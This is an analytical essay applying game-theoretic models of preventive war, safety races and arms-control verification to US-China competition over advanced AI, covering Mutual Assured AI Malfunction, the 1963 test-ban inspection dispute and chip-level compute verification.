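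Just before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. If two states are dividing $100 and war would cost each of them $20, a state that is 95 percent sure of winning wants at least $75 and one that is 50 percent sure wants at least $30, which adds up to $5 more than is available. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how good its own untested army had become. It could not use this knowledge in the negotiations because the Russians had no reason to believe mere announcements, and a convincing explanation would have given away the plan of attack.

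Even AI developers don't know how well a test score predicts useful work, so much of the doubt about AI does not come from private information. Fearon argues that two fully rational governments with the same evidence would reach the same estimate, however vague. Rendall and colleagues expect the two sides to reach different conclusions because nobody can measure AI properly. In Fearon's terms, this explanation relies on bounded rationality, the limited ability of real people to reason through a complicated problem. Fearon finds that entirely plausible as a source of disagreement, but openness would do less to resolve it than to resolve a disagreement caused by private information, because two governments could exchange all their test results and still argue about what the results would mean in a war.

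Fearon's other main cause of war does not depend on uncertainty. A state that is about to become much stronger cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain once it has the power to demand more. Its rival may therefore attack now, even if the two agree about the present and future balance of power. According to Fearon, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this problem contributes more than private information to the risk of war before one state reaches superintelligence. If that is right, even a perfect measure of AI capability would leave the larger source of risk in place.

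### How an innocent state comes under attack

Most large and rapid shifts in power come from a government's decision to arm, as Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out, and a rival can try to deter a decision. Their model has two players. The "target" may arm in secret, and the "deterrer" may attack to stop it. The basic version runs as follows:

1. The target decides whether to pay a cost k for new arms, which take one period to become usable.
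2. The deterrer looks for signs of arming. If the target has armed, the deterrer finds out with probability d. If the target has not armed, the deterrer sees nothing.
3. The deterrer either attacks or offers the target a share of whatever they are disputing.
4. If there was no attack, any new arms come into service and the two bargain again, with an armed target now able to demand more.

Let B be what the arms would add to the target's later share, discounted because it comes later, and let C be what the deterrer loses by fighting now instead of settling. If B is no larger than k, the arms are not worth buying. If B is larger than k but no larger than C, the target arms and the deterrer puts up with it, because a stronger rival is cheaper than a war. The dangerous case is the one where B exceeds both. Even then the target stays unarmed and the deterrer stays at peace if

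(1 − d) × B ≤ k

The left side is the target's expected gain from arming if the deterrer attacks whenever it finds out. When arming is fully visible, d is 1 and the left side is zero, so no target would spend anything on arms that are certain to bring an attack. The threat of preventive attack then keeps the peace without being carried out.

Suppose B is 40, C is 20 and k is 10. The formulas in the paper's appendix then give these results:

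| Chance of detecting arms | Target arms | Deterrer attacks | Share of attacks on an unarmed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | Never | Never | None |

With a detection rate of 50 percent, the deterrer attacks every time it finds arms and half the time when it finds nothing. Finding nothing still leaves an even chance that the target has armed, and 0.5 × 40 equals the loss of 20 from an attack, so the rule for precaution favors neither attacking nor waiting. The target can't safely settle on one policy either. If it never armed, the deterrer would stop attacking without evidence, and the target would then gain by arming. If it always armed, the deterrer would always attack. Governments don't decide on war at random, so these percentages are best read as each side's uncertainty about what the other will do.

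In the model, the deterrer attacks unarmed states because they look exactly like armed ones that have escaped detection. This is more unsettling than an attack caused by panic or bad analysis, because the deterrer reads its evidence correctly.

Improving monitoring so that it detects arming 70 percent of the time instead of 50 spares many innocent targets but barely changes the risk of an attack. The target also arms more often, because the deterrer is more reassured when monitoring finds nothing. At 75 percent, arming stops being worthwhile and the risk of an attack drops from about 60 percent to zero.

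Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The invaders found no active programme to build weapons of mass destruction. David Lake, whose own account of that war they dispute, wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that their key innovation was to include the delay between investing in arms and being able to win with them. Without that delay, the deterrer would have no time to attack first.

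### When knowledge makes a race less safe

The danger in a technology race may be an accident instead of a war. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and the chance of a disaster that ruins everyone is 1 minus that team's safety level.

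The result depends on two numbers, μ and e. A high μ means that ability matters much more than anything a team could gain by cutting corners. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, for teams that don't care who wins, to 1, for teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table applies the formulas to two teams.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2 | Risk of disaster when e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5 |
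|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own ability | 0% | 50% |
| Their own ability only | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, it is never more dangerous for teams to know nothing about anyone's ability than to know their own or everyone's. A team without that information has no particular reason to take risks. When everyone's ability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, and almost none if the two teams are nearly level. When teams know only their own ability, the weak ones take the risks, which is why public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low.

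Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to the case of total ignorance, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. That description doesn't fit today's developers well. They still can't say exactly what their models can do, but they can compare years of results with their competitors'.

The highest score always wins in that model, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, considered this too strong an assumption. They added luck. With two states, the chance that the one ahead wins is

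1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is the difference in their scores and m is how decisive the race is. If the lead is 0.2 and m is 1, the state ahead wins 55 percent of the time. If m is 20, it wins 98 percent of the time.

This change reverses much of the earlier warning about public knowledge. States that learn each other's ability may compete less if they are far apart, or cut corners to win if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, unless the race is highly decisive, the first effect is stronger and public knowledge is less dangerous than each state knowing only its own ability.

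The American atomic bomb project shows that ignorance of a rival can also encourage risk-taking. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and wanted more calculations and tests first. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the US government's preference for speed partly to uncertainty about how far Germany's bomb project had advanced. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb, he would have done nothing to support the American one.

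Learning that a rival is far behind is not always reassuring. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a finding by Stafford and others that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. A bitter enemy might use it sooner.

### Ambiguity in place of weapons

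Hiding one's strength can also reduce the number of weapons in the world. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, studied a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction and refuses to let inspectors in. Because a big power cannot rule the weapons out, the small power gets some of their protection without owning any, and so has less reason to acquire them. But the ambiguity may lead the big power to make harmful mistakes, and it does not always protect the small power from attack.

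The small power can also make statements that have no direct consequences for it. Baliga and Sjöström find that these can still be useful by prompting an inspection when the big power would gain most from one. A tough statement makes an inspection more likely, but it must also go with a greater risk that the small power is really arming. Otherwise, the small power would say whatever suited it.

A state with two enemies may also benefit from ambiguity. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) models a state facing one adversary inclined to attack a weak country and another inclined to attack a country that is becoming strong. Whether ambiguity helps the state depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. A middle-sized country might have similar reasons to be vague about its military AI. The United States and China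 have less use for ambiguity as a substitute for capability, since both are already building AI as fast as they can.

The disagreement among these models about the value of information is smaller than it looks, because they measure different harms.

| Model | Harm | Effect of better information about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Fearon | War between states that could have settled | Less war from misjudged strength, no help with broken promises |
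| Debs and Monteiro | Preventive attack | Fewer attacks, and none once detection is good enough |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Disaster from unsafe development | More risk than total ignorance, mixed compared with private knowledge |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Disaster from unsafe development | Less risk than private knowledge, unless small leads decide the race |
| Baliga and Sjöström | Acquisition of weapons | More reason to acquire them, fewer mistaken attacks |

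Publishing every developer's progress could therefore prevent a mistaken attack while also leading two evenly matched developers to skip their safety tests.

### Which assumptions fit AI

The preventive-war model probably fits AI worst in its cost of arming, k. In that model, the target buys arms only to become stronger, whereas companies would build data centres and train models even if no government wanted them. The extra cost of turning that work towards military dominance might be small. If k falls from 10 to 1 in the example above, the detection rate needed for peace rises from 75 to 97.5 percent. If k is zero, peace requires perfect detection. A state may also become much stronger through AI without ever deciding to arm, in which case its rival has no decision to deter.

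The cost of attacking, C, fits better, at least for nuclear powers. Fearon argues in the Perry World House and RAND collection that AGI is unlikely to let one nuclear power disarm another or defend itself perfectly. The attacker would have to get an enormously complex operation right without a realistic test, against an enemy that could use decoys, random movements and systems cut off from any network. If Fearon is right, C stays very large. In the model, when C is above B, the rival arms and the deterrer does not attack, however poor the monitoring.

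*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers what would follow if superintelligence could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, as people who want to race for it often suppose. The rival's survival would be at stake, so it would have good reason to attack data centres and chip factories first, and might hope to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways an attack might be avoided: the rival could be unaware of what is at stake, it could think it might win the race itself, or the project could stay secret. They consider secrecy unlikely at the scale required. That view was reasonable in 2024, but it is less certain after the news that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders assumed.

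In the same collection, Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, so a government that mistakenly thought its deterrent was about to fail would act as if Fearon were wrong.

Nobody knows how decisive a race for superintelligence would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology refines an existing one, and much less so when researchers have to search widely for ideas. AI has elements of both. In their model, each state chooses its level of safety once, and one state wins, whereas AI developers release new systems every few months and can become more careful after an accident. In one extension of the model, the loser's conduct also affects the chance of disaster, which makes the race more dangerous. This extension seems to fit AI well, because a careless developer in second place could still cause harm.

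### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In early 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and his coauthors Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of attack to keep the peace. They named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine that a state that attacks can expect devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, by anything from hacking to missile strikes.

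Hendrycks and colleagues think this stand-off will arise naturally, because no major power would let a rival gain such an advantage. To make it safer, they propose that states talk to each other and verify what they are told, prepare methods of sabotage, watch each other's projects, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would not kill civilians.

MAIM resembles the preventive-war model, except that each state is both deterrer and target. In that model, an attacker loses less by sabotage than by war. Suppose sabotage cuts C from 20 to 5, with detection still at 50 percent. The target then makes its bid in only 22 percent of cases instead of 67, so sabotage deters better than war. The deterrer attacks in 56 percent of cases instead of 67, but because suspicion is now reason enough to attack, 70 percent of the attacks hit a state that was making no bid, compared with 25 percent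 before.

Sabotage may also delay a rival only briefly. In a longer version of their game, Debs and Monteiro spread the cost of an attack over the time for which it stops the target from arming. If each period counts for 90 percent of the one before, a cost of 20 is 2.9 per period when the attack stops the target for ten periods, but 10.5 when it stops the target for one. Destroying a power station might gain an attacker months, while corrupting a training run might gain only weeks, and the attacker might then have to try again.

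The most direct criticism of MAIM is Arnold's August 2025 AI Frontiers article, which used DeepSeek-R1 to show how hard AI is to observe. Arnold fears that false alarms could set off retaliation and escalation, and that missed warnings could let one state reach superintelligence unopposed.

False alarms make the problem worse than it is in the model, where an innocent target never produces a suspicious sign. Suppose one large AI project in twenty is a bid for dominance, and that monitoring flags 90 percent of such bids and 10 percent of innocent projects. Out of 1,000 projects, it would flag 45 of the 50 bids and 95 of the 950 innocent projects, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. A state could demand stronger evidence before acting, but it would then miss more bids.

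Besides the difficulty of judging progress from chips, Arnold raises three problems:

- Progress could come too fast. If an AI reached superintelligence within days, spies might not notice and report it in time, and each side might decide to attack early because it expected the other to do so.
- The work takes place in many laboratories, often at several sites each. Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier to penetrate than Chinese ones, though Chinese companies publish more of their models.
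- Spying that is good enough to measure a rival's progress is also good enough to steal it.

A state that feared sabotage would also want to look weaker than it was. Arnold expects disinformation that understates progress, whereas the usual worry is that states will bluff by exaggerating their strength. MAIM would therefore give governments a new reason to hide the progress that their rivals are supposed to watch, what Fearon calls an incentive to misrepresent.

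Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated some of this in the original proposal. They wanted states to learn to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody would attack a data centre that only served consumers. They thought hacking and sabotage would be fairly easy, and they expected AI to help with verification once development needed fewer chips or less central organisation. Arnold replies that governments may not draw such distinctions correctly or quickly enough, and that the verification tools do not exist yet.

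Arnold makes a strong case that states would make mistakes under MAIM. It is harder to say whether they would make fewer without it, because Hendrycks and colleagues claim that rivals will consider sabotage whether or not anyone endorses the idea. Mueller also points out that if sabotage is secret, a victim who can't tell who attacked cannot credibly threaten to retaliate, so states have less reason to hold back from attacking on thin evidence.

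### Whether faster progress would bring clarity

Sarah Kreps, also writing in the Perry World House and RAND collection, thinks the unclear period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. A year before Rendall and colleagues, Kreps contrasted AI with "countable" nuclear systems and argued that states will assume the worst when they can't tell what a rival is building. Kreps draws the unusual conclusion that, if uncertainty is the danger, moving through that period quickly and visibly may be safer than prolonging it.

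Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or a round of sanctions might escalate, and if rival systems gave similar forecasts, leaders would be less likely to misread each other. Kreps imagines separate systems that share some testing rules and formats, because a single system under the United Nations seems politically and technically implausible. For the forecasts to reduce misunderstandings, a government would have to trust that its rival had not shaped them.

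The argument depends on what Kreps calls a moderate level of transparency, in which governments and competing companies can see test results, the scale of training or other signs of progress even if the models remain private. Kreps concedes that a state that opens up while its rival does not could be at a disadvantage. Most of the benefit seems to come from transparency, which a slow, open race would also provide. A fast race that drove developers into secrecy would shorten the uncertain period but make rivals' progress harder to see during it.

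Miles Brundage argues in the next chapter that speed itself is the danger, because companies cut corners to stay ahead. Developers who once delayed releasing a model for many months now often describe outside testing that lasted days or weeks. Brundage acknowledges that better safety procedures explain part of the change.

A shorter period of danger is safer only if the yearly risk does not rise too much. If the chance of a major crisis is 2 percent each year, the total risk over twenty years is about 33 percent. If moving twice as fast cut the period to ten years but raised the yearly chance to 5 percent, the total would be about 40 percent. At 3 percent a year, it would be about 26 percent, and Kreps would be right. No one has a reliable estimate of the yearly risk at either pace.

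Events have partly tested the link between speed and clarity. In September 2025 Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, and progress since then has been faster than that suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI now disclose more about their training, but the lead of Anthropic's unreleased models over its released ones has also grown.

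## What inspection would reveal and what it would expose

Several of the formal models suggest that rivals would be safer if they could see more of each other's work. A government with nothing to hide could open its data centres to foreign inspectors, but governments rarely do anything like this. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Access that shows whether a state is arming can also show its enemy where to strike or what to copy.

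Their model builds on the work of Debs and Monteiro, but lets the state that might arm open itself to monitoring. For a deal to hold, monitoring must detect cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the deal.

The first requirement sets a floor. If gains count equally whenever they come, a state has no reason to cheat in secret when

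(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

where λ is the chance that a secret arms effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the effort. S is the benefit of the deal, which a cheat would lose, and G is how much better off success would leave the cheat than punishment would. Suppose S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 5 percent chance of success per period, monitoring has to catch it about 16 percent of the time. If the chance is 10 percent, monitoring has to catch it 44 percent of the time.

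Monitoring must not expose too much, which limits how high its detection rate can be. If the maximum is 30 percent, the two states can agree to limit the slower programme but not the faster one, which requires a higher rate. AI that improves quickly would likewise raise the minimum detection rate needed for an agreement.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq could safely accept very little inspection. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them, but he also lived in them, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security. Coe and Vaynman argue that he obstructed inspectors to protect himself, while senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. Iraq had in fact suspended its programmes by 1996.

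A state may also refuse inspection to hide weakness. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how far Britain's stocks of war material had run down. A government that turned inspectors away from its AI laboratories could be hiding a lead or the lack of one.

Better inspection methods can sometimes allow states to accept more inspection. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. American designers later found a way to monitor the exit of a Soviet missile factory with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were mostly protecting waste and incompetence. The two governments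 signed the treaty in 1987.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. Moscow offered up to three visits a year and Washington asked for seven. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) regards both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept.

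American records support this view. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) reproduces a letter in which President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, reminded the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the West had already come down from about twenty inspections. According to the department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), the American arms control chief, William Foster, said in February that official policy was ten but that six would be acceptable. Twelve days later, according to the department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), McNamara thought "6 or 8 to 10" would be enough.

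Foster expected 40 to 50 unexplained events a year in the Soviet Union and thought intelligence might explain as many as half. Suppose 25 remained. A secret test series might involve six explosions, roughly the number American scientists thought they needed to turn one new device into a weapon. If inspectors chose sites at random, their chance of visiting at least one test site would be as follows.

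| Inspections a year | One of the 25 events is a test | Six of the 25 are tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 58% |
| 7 | 28% | 90% |
| 10 | 40% | 97% |
| 20 | 80% | 100% |

Seven inspections are clearly better than three, but whether a 58 percent risk of exposure is enough to deter a government depends on how much it would gain from the tests and how much it would lose if caught. Foster's staff thought the Soviets could get away with one small test or a few, but not with a meaningful series. John McCone, the head of the CIA, thought they could hide a useful series by spreading it over several locations.

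The Soviet Union objected that inspections could be used for espionage. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, offered to accept reasonable precautions to prevent inspectors from spying on the way to a site. He also conceded that a suspicious tremor might come from the area of a secret defence installation, and called this "a real problem".

A compromise of five inspections might not have saved the ban, because the two sides had not agreed on how inspectors would work. Moscow wanted to settle the number first, and Washington the procedures. The gap in numbers was partly a misunderstanding. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviets believed an American negotiator had offered two to four inspections, while he insisted he had said eight to ten. They had talked without an interpreter. In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of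 two or three, and the treaty signed in August did not ban underground tests.

Some Americans did not want a test ban at all. At a meeting in April, described in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963), General Maxwell Taylor said on behalf of the military chiefs that a ban was against the national interest. This is a problem for Coe and Vaynman's argument that domestic quarrels over verification persist only because of the trade-off. They reason that if inspection exposed nothing beyond compliance, each government could accept whatever monitoring the other side's hawks demanded. Taylor did complain about inadequate safeguards, but better ones probably would not have won him over.

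Opponents of an agreement can also exploit real technical doubts. A state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, and Daley notes that estimates of how hard this is depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Critics of a test ban could choose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest. *The politics of verification* (1993) accuses them of misrepresenting such uncertainties as a fatal flaw in seismic monitoring.

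### A duty to declare training runs

Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, applies this history to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers, and let the other side monitor it. The agreement is meant to give both governments warning, so that neither has to mobilise in a panic when a rival's new model appears. It would not cap the size of runs.

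National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large data centres to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly run technical office would compare those records with chip inventories and could ask for access to a site if something looked wrong. The table is a rough guide to what each kind of evidence might expose.

| What the office would check | Who could supply it | What else it might disclose |
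|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Chip makers, cloud companies, data-centre operators | How fast the country could mobilise its computing, and where the bottlenecks are |
| Connections between chips and traffic over them | Data-centre operators | How a laboratory organises a large training run |
| How busy the chips are | Data-centre operators | The rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and how often equipment fails |
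| What the chips are computing | AI laboratories | Training methods, and which sites do national-security work |

The risk of disclosure would grow with time, because a rival could store the records and analyse them later with better AI. It could also combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers.

Daley expects a feedback loop to follow. A government that fears espionage restricts the data it hands over, which makes the other government less sure that its rival is complying. The second government's critics at home use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the first government's fear. Better software for analyzing the data would not necessarily help, because it would be better at both spotting a hidden training run and extracting secrets from innocent records.

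The loop is plausible, but the missile treaty shows that it need not escalate indefinitely. Negotiators moved from a demand for almost unlimited access to a narrower one that both sides could accept. But they had about seven years, and the missiles they were limiting changed slowly.

The agreement also requires both countries to value warning of the other's advances more than the chance to surprise the other with their own. If the country that is ahead thinks its advantage will last and prove decisive, it has little reason to disclose what it is about to train. By most estimates the United States is ahead, so its willingness to join would depend heavily on how much it values its lead.

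### Proof from the chip

AI may have an equivalent of the sensor at the factory gate. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to make checkable claims about what the chip has done. A simple version could work like this:

1. The processor records how much computation its chip performs for each job.
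2. It signs the record with a secret digital key, so that any later change to the record would show.
3. Software at the data centre adds up the signed records from all the chips that worked on the same training run.
4. The joint office receives the total, or only a mathematical proof that the total is below the threshold.

The last step could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The office would learn that a run was small enough to go undeclared, but would not see the model's weights, training data or code. A developer might still split one large run among several companies, so the office would also need rules for deciding which jobs count as one run.

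The rival would have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial designs are secure enough, because their makers work in a hurry and plan for weaker attackers than a foreign intelligence service. China and the United States might also each suspect a hidden weakness in the other's design. One solution is to give each chip two processors, one from each side, and lock the device if their outputs differ. This might double the cost of the security equipment, for example from 5 to 10 percent of the cost of the chip.

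Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If they took apart one finished device in a thousand and could always recognise tampering, their chance of catching at least one of n altered devices would be

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 63 percent for 1,000 devices and almost 100 percent for 10,000. That would be a serious obstacle to a large secret training run. But someone who wanted to smuggle out a finished model might need to alter only one device, and the chance of catching it this way would be a tenth of one percent.

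Most of this is still a proposal, though chip makers already sell security modules and tamper-resistant parts that provide some of the needed functions. Daley cites an experiment that measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks, but considers it unproven that this would work for a whole regime against a hostile state. New processors would also not cover chips already in use. Aarne and Petrie propose putting older AI chips on an international register. Covering the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would require cooperation from the countries that host them.

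### What a count of computation would miss

Even with accurate reports from every chip, the two governments would be measuring computation rather than capability. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations, for example, would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

Better methods would also wear the threshold away. If the amount of computation needed for a given result fell by a factor g each year, then after t years the largest undeclared run would be worth

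gᵗ

times as much as when the agreement began. With g at 3, that is nine times as much after two years. The governments could cut the threshold to a ninth to keep up, but they would then have to declare many more runs, most of them probably commercial, and expose more of their industry to each other. Whenever methods improved, they would have to choose between a weaker warning and more disclosure.

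The count would miss most growth in capability after release, because a finished model can use more computation without a new training run. The guarantee processors could in principle record everyday use as well, but those records would cover banks, hospitals and armies, so governments would probably be even less willing to share them.

Daley accepts that the regime would provide a warning sign but not a measure of capability. The warning would come too late to prevent anything if an inspector discovered a secret run after the developer had copied the finished model. Even a prompt declaration could mislead, as news of Germany's early battleship orders did in 1909. A government that learned of a large training run would know when it began but would still have to guess how good the model would be.

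The inspection regime would be more useful for ruling things out. Without it, a planner in Beijing or Washington can always imagine a secret training run ten times larger than any known one. Reliable chip records would make that fear much harder to sustain, though counting chips could rule out few other worst cases about AI.

The count would also affect developers' behavior. After SALT froze the number of missile launchers, both sides put more warheads on each missile. An AI developer that disliked disclosure could keep its training runs just below the threshold and seek gains from better methods and heavier use of its models, which a rival would find hardest to see.
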